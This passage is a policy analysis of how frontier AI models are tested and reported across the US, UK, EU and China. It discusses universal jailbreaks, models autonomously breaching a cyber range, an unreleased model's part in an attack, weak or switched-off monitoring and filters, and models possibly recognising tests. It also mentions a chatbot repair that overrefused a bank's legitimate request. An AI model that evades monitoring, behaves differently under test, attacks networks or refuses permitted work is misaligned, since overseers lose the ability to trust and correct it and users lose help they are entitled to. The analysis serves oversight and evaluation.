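OpenAI wants Congress to make testing by the center compulsory. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed his June order, would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before public release, once the center has enough staff and equipment. The center would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. It could not block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded.

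The plan also includes annual audits and regular technical assessments by organisations that the center certifies. These assessments would cover powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but would have little effect on companies that did not sell to the government.

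One weakness of the deadline is that the developer could release the model without penalty if the center did not finish its evaluation in time, even if the cause was a lack of staff or computers. A deadline protects companies from endless delay, but Congress could let the center extend it once for a model that performed worryingly in early tests.

OpenAI's plan would legally require reports of critical incidents involving "deployed models". A month after OpenAI published the plan, one of its unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The plan might not require a report of a similar attack unless "deployed" included models that a company was only testing.

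OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A single set of rules would be simpler than a different one in every state, and OpenAI says California's and New York's requirements should be the starting point. However, states could no longer set stricter rules if the federal ones turned out to be weak. Overriding state law before the center could do its job would also leave a gap in oversight.

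Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could also block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

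Test results would matter much more under Amodei's plan than under OpenAI's, which would let a developer publish an alarming finding, explain why it disagreed, and release the model. Amodei's plan would let the government act before training had finished, and the waiting period would leave time for tests that do not fit into the last days before a launch. But officials would have to judge an unfinished model from early results and forecasts, which takes more expertise than reading a finished report.

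David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A large company can pay for evaluators and absorb delays more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would strongly influence rules it helped to write. But a government power to stop training would also apply to Anthropic, and few companies would want that just to burden rivals. The objection is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep companies from drafting the tests alone, but a weaker reason to have no compulsory tests.

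Both proposals also conflict with the administration's policy. The June order rules out its use to create a licensing system, and Trump's remarks on the accord suggest he has little interest in new obligations. A developer can currently withdraw from federal testing without breaking any federal testing law.

### Testing by the British government

The United Kingdom tests models through the AI Security Institute, a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It chooses its own tests but has no legal power to require developers to provide a model, so it works through voluntary agreements with them.

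Companies can gain from agreeing to government testing because skilled attackers try to break their safeguards, and the institute learns how good those safeguards are. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart access to non-public versions of their filters. The government testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

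The institute also publishes some of its results, including *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, released on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company's network, which the institute had hardened without deliberately planting a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

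In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Eight months later, the institute could no longer tell the two strongest OpenAI models apart on its hardest network. It will need a harder network to measure further progress.

The institute had the safeguards switched off, so the result measures the models' abilities, not the risk from an ordinary customer's account. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack, but a criminal who could break into a network like the test one for less than $200 could afford to try many companies.

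The report also shows why it is useful for an authority to test models itself. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, and the institute concluded that its test result supported the rating, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone. They also know about the set-up error and can take it into account when judging the result. The American center has recently been silent, so readers get neither benefit from its work.

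However, the institute published its findings two weeks after the date of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it had no power to delay the release. It also depends on developers' cooperation, and a company that disliked a published result could give it less access next time. Larkfield might never hear from the institute, because the institute does not have to test every model and Larkfield does not have to request a test.

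### China's question banks and filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. Models that a company only develops or uses internally do not need to be filed.

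The current standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a February 2024 technical document as the main reference. The "T" means it is recommended, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Each provider writes its own question banks, which must meet minimum sizes and cover the listed risks, and then tests its service on a random sample of the questions.

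| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third and last test discourages cheating, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test perfectly but fail this one. Larkfield's repair caused excessive refusals, which stopped a bank's training department from getting help with a fraud-awareness course.

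Fixed numbers also make the assessment fairly predictable. In the refusal test, a chatbot may answer no more than 15 of 300 forbidden questions. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 90% would almost never pass, and one at exactly 95% would pass slightly more than half the time, so a company that wants to be confident of passing needs a rate above 95%. A small firm can run all three tests without hiring a team of expert attackers, and an official can repeat them.

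An attacker is interested in the 5% of forbidden questions that the chatbot answers. Each one counts as a single failure out of 300, even if the answer would help thousands of criminals. The sample also doesn't measure how the chatbot responds to a persistent attacker. Larkfield's original chatbot would have earned full marks for refusing direct questions about fraud, despite the weakness its tester found.

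The pass rates are also less comparable than they look, because two providers could both report 96% after writing questions of very different difficulty. For general questions, the standard calls for checks by people, keywords and an automated classifier. Larkfield's own grader missed polite, ordinary advice on keeping a bank customer on the telephone, and a keyword check would probably miss it too.

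The regulator makes its own checks in addition to the provider's assessment. The provider submits its assessment report, question banks and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them before the national office completes the filing. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials also test the models directly with batches of questions. An employee of one company said it had failed its first review without a clear explanation, made adjustments by guesswork and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months.

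When officials ask unseen questions, a company is less able to rely on answers prepared only for its own question bank. But a provider that does not know why it failed may simply make its chatbot refuse more questions, especially about politics, which can happen without making the chatbot much harder to attack.

The filing lets the Chinese regulator decide whether each covered service may launch publicly, a power the EU, American and British authorities lack. The regulator uses this power mainly to control what chatbots tell the public, which a question bank can check fairly well. A question bank would reveal much less about whether an agent could break into a hardened network, because testing that requires having the model act over many hours.

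### The systems side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026, with New York's law due to take effect in January.

| | Who designs the test | Who runs it | What the authority receives | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, under the Code's general principles if it has signed | The developer, with external evaluators for many signatories' models | From signatories, a Framework and Model Reports; from all providers of models with systemic risk, incident reports and documents on request | Demand information, test the model, restrict or recall it, and impose fines |
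| California | The developer | The developer | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports; the framework and model reports are public | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | The developer | The developer | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| US federal government | Federal agencies, partly in secret | Federal agencies | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Share its assessment with the developer; the June order creates no power to block a release |
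| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute | The AI Security Institute | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Advise the developer and publish findings |
| China | The provider writes questions to a national standard; officials add their own | The provider, followed by official checks | An assessment report, the question banks and a list of blocked keywords | Withhold the filing that a covered service needs, and order a service to suspend operation |

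## How complete and reliable the reports are

Larkfield submits its Model Report to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders such as journalists, customers and independent researchers cannot check whether it is complete. They can judge only what developers publish or choose to show them, mainly frameworks, system cards and risk reports. The confidential documents may be much better than these.

### Scores for the safety frameworks

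Researchers can assess a developer's framework without seeing any test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

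| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies have the least to learn from one another in the last area, how much risk they will accept and how they measure it. All twelve scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so a red-team result cannot show whether the risk exceeds their limit.

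Most companies scored near zero on identifying unknown risks, the category that includes open-ended red-teaming. Their frameworks concentrated on familiar risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and barely committed the companies to looking for others. The Code requires signatories to do some open-ended testing, so their later frameworks should score better.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies avoided firm commitments on the most important decisions, saying, for example, that they "may consider" pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

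These scores rate companies' written commitments, and a company may test its models well despite a vague framework or ignore an excellent one. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes partly from within SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, because SaferAI's Siméon Campos was the lead author of the 2025 paper that supplied it. Anthropic's 34% therefore means that its framework contained about a third of what SaferAI looks for, not that Anthropic controls a third of its risks.

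Two indexes cover more than the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains, but its evidence on outside testing came largely from the companies' own survey answers. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 40 out of 100. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, got no points for disclosing information about their models. No developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate test scores.

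### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is much more detailed than a framework. Its 186 pages cover the company's models up to 15 July, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

To support the "low" rating, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm. It considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Misalignment might still appear only in particular situations, and Anthropic relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in those cases. It lists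 weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR's staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all their conclusions.

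Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A reviewer can agree that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited, and still distrust the developer's methods for detecting risk. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion for reasons that more capable models will undermine, and the conclusion would then have to rest on the report's own methods.

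The internal version also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples that the company had withheld from the public. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), likewise notes that some weaknesses in the monitoring appear only in the unredacted text. Anthropic had a plausible reason to leave them out, since a list of gaps would help anyone planning to steal or misuse a model. But the omission made the published report more reassuring than the full one, and the public would not have known this without METR.

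### More access, less to publish

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's previous risk report about models that could automate research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample of 20 people and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 5% of the total, as a "no".

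METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version in response to the review.

By November METR had far more information, because Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt action while the danger is still small, so a developer that doesn't notice crossing it loses time to prepare, even if nothing has gone wrong.

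The extra access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

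The October review had little evidence but no redactions. The November assessment had much more evidence, but readers could not see most of it and had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR does not sell models. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second group of reviewers would have been most useful.

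### Faults the developer had not noticed

A developer's honest report can also be wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August report and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

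When the February report appeared during those eleven months, Anthropic had not noticed the problem. A red team would probably have missed it too, because red-teamers learn whether a filter stops their attacks on the system they are testing, but not whether the filter is on everywhere else. An engineer would have had a better chance of finding it by sending one harmless trigger phrase through every route to the model and checking whether the filter responded.

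Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the August report's other awkward admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Comparisons between companies can mislead here, because a company that publishes its failures looks worse than one that doesn't. If the AI Office reacted more harshly to admitted faults than to hidden ones, companies would soon disclose less.

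### A standard for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the more important a safety claim about the most advanced models is, the weaker the evidence for it tends to be, whereas researchers in most of machine learning expect stronger evidence for more important claims. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a claim that a model falls below the danger threshold for biological weapons may come as a few paragraphs with no protocol. Independent researchers could not reproduce the safety results even for Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and two outside evaluations.

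A May 2026 proposal would require authors who submit papers to the NeurIPS conference to list each safety claim separately, with the test conditions and what remained uncertain. The list is meant to fit with STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests. The strength of the claims authors could make would depend on who could examine the evidence.

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
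|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only, and no argument for releasing the model |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the middle level with an invented model that passes a test of 2,400 dangerous prompts. A panel sees the prompts, the scores and the grader's instructions, and finds the claim adequately supported. It adds three caveats: the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers gave the model no tools, and nobody checked whether the model recognised the test.

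The panel in this example seems too generous. If the grader were wrong about 8% of all 2,400 replies, it would have misjudged about 190, and a few dangerous answers among those could change the result. Still, the panel's published caveats would let a reader make that calculation, which a report that said only "passed" would not.

Disclosure could help attackers, but the proposal addresses this risk reasonably well, since medical ethics boards and the teams that coordinate repairs of software flaws already examine sensitive material without publishing it. The risk also doesn't justify withholding everything, because an attacker gains very little from knowing how many attempts a red team made, how long it worked or how often its grader was wrong.

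Trade secrets are harder to handle because the method that makes a test informative may also show a competitor how to build a better model. Anthropic's redactions in November were meant to keep information from rival developers. The proposed panel would bar industry researchers from voting. Members would have to stand aside if they had co-written a paper with someone at the developer in the past five years or taken its money in the past two. These rules would reduce the risk of leaks and favouritism, but they would also shrink the already small pool of reviewers.

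Companies could also avoid a conference's rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of a leading conference, but this probably applies more to their researchers than to their sales departments. The AI Office is in a stronger position than a conference because it can demand the evidence.

Reviewing the evidence also takes much less time than repeating the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. At 50 hours for each test, reviewing four tests on each of 15 models would take 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour days. Repeating tests of Larkfield's size would take 6,000 days. The reviewers would miss any weakness the developer never attacked, but they could see what the developer had left out and choose a few tests worth repeating.

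### One finding, three groups of readers

Larkfield does not have to choose between publishing the whole record of how its tester obtained live coaching and publishing nothing.

| Who sees it | What Larkfield could show them | Why others should not see it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Five qualified people got live coaching on the eighth day of attacks; about 1.3% of attempts produced a dangerous reply, with the grader's error rates; the repair withstood 60 attempts, so the upper limit is about 5% | No reason for secrecy |
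| Vetted evaluators and the AI Office | All prompts and replies from the test, the filter's rules, the helpful-only version, and the untested attack with separate cards and devices | A gang could use them |
| The AI Office only | Internal messages about the launch date, plans for the next model, and police information about victims | Evaluators may later work for a competitor, and victims have a right to privacy |

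The public version gives a bank enough to ask Larkfield sensible questions, such as why the retest had only 60 attempts.

Vetted evaluators need the second level to repeat the attack and try to extend it. They also need to be able to question the people who ran the test. For its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

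The third level should stay small. Larkfield should not put the untested attack there, even to limit how many people know about it, because the officials who received it might have no time to try it, while an evaluator could do so within days. Commercial plans and personal data can go there, because an evaluator can test the chatbot without them.

At this level, the AI Office could check Larkfield's internal messages and rely on what it found. The public could not check them, so it would have good reason to treat any claim based on them as background. This differs from the "restricted" level in the NeurIPS proposal, where no outsider can examine the evidence at all.

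The hardest decision is whom to tell that a weakness remains. If Larkfield announces that a gang might get round its filter, some gangs will try, but the bank will think the repair is complete if Larkfield says nothing. Larkfield could tell the evaluators and the AI Office immediately, and the public after a fixed period, say 90 days, whether or not it had found a repair. Without a fixed date, it could keep the weakness secret for as long as the repair remained difficult.

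Until then, Larkfield could copy METR's practice and describe what it has left out. In its summary, it might state that it has withheld the details of one untested attack, and that its decision to launch depends on that attack being too expensive for most criminals. Readers would then know which part of the argument to doubt. The AI Office could also publish totals across all developers, such as how many Model Reports gave the grader's error rates or the reason for stopping a test. This would give outsiders, who are not allowed to read the reports, their first evidence of the reports' quality without exposing any company's secrets.
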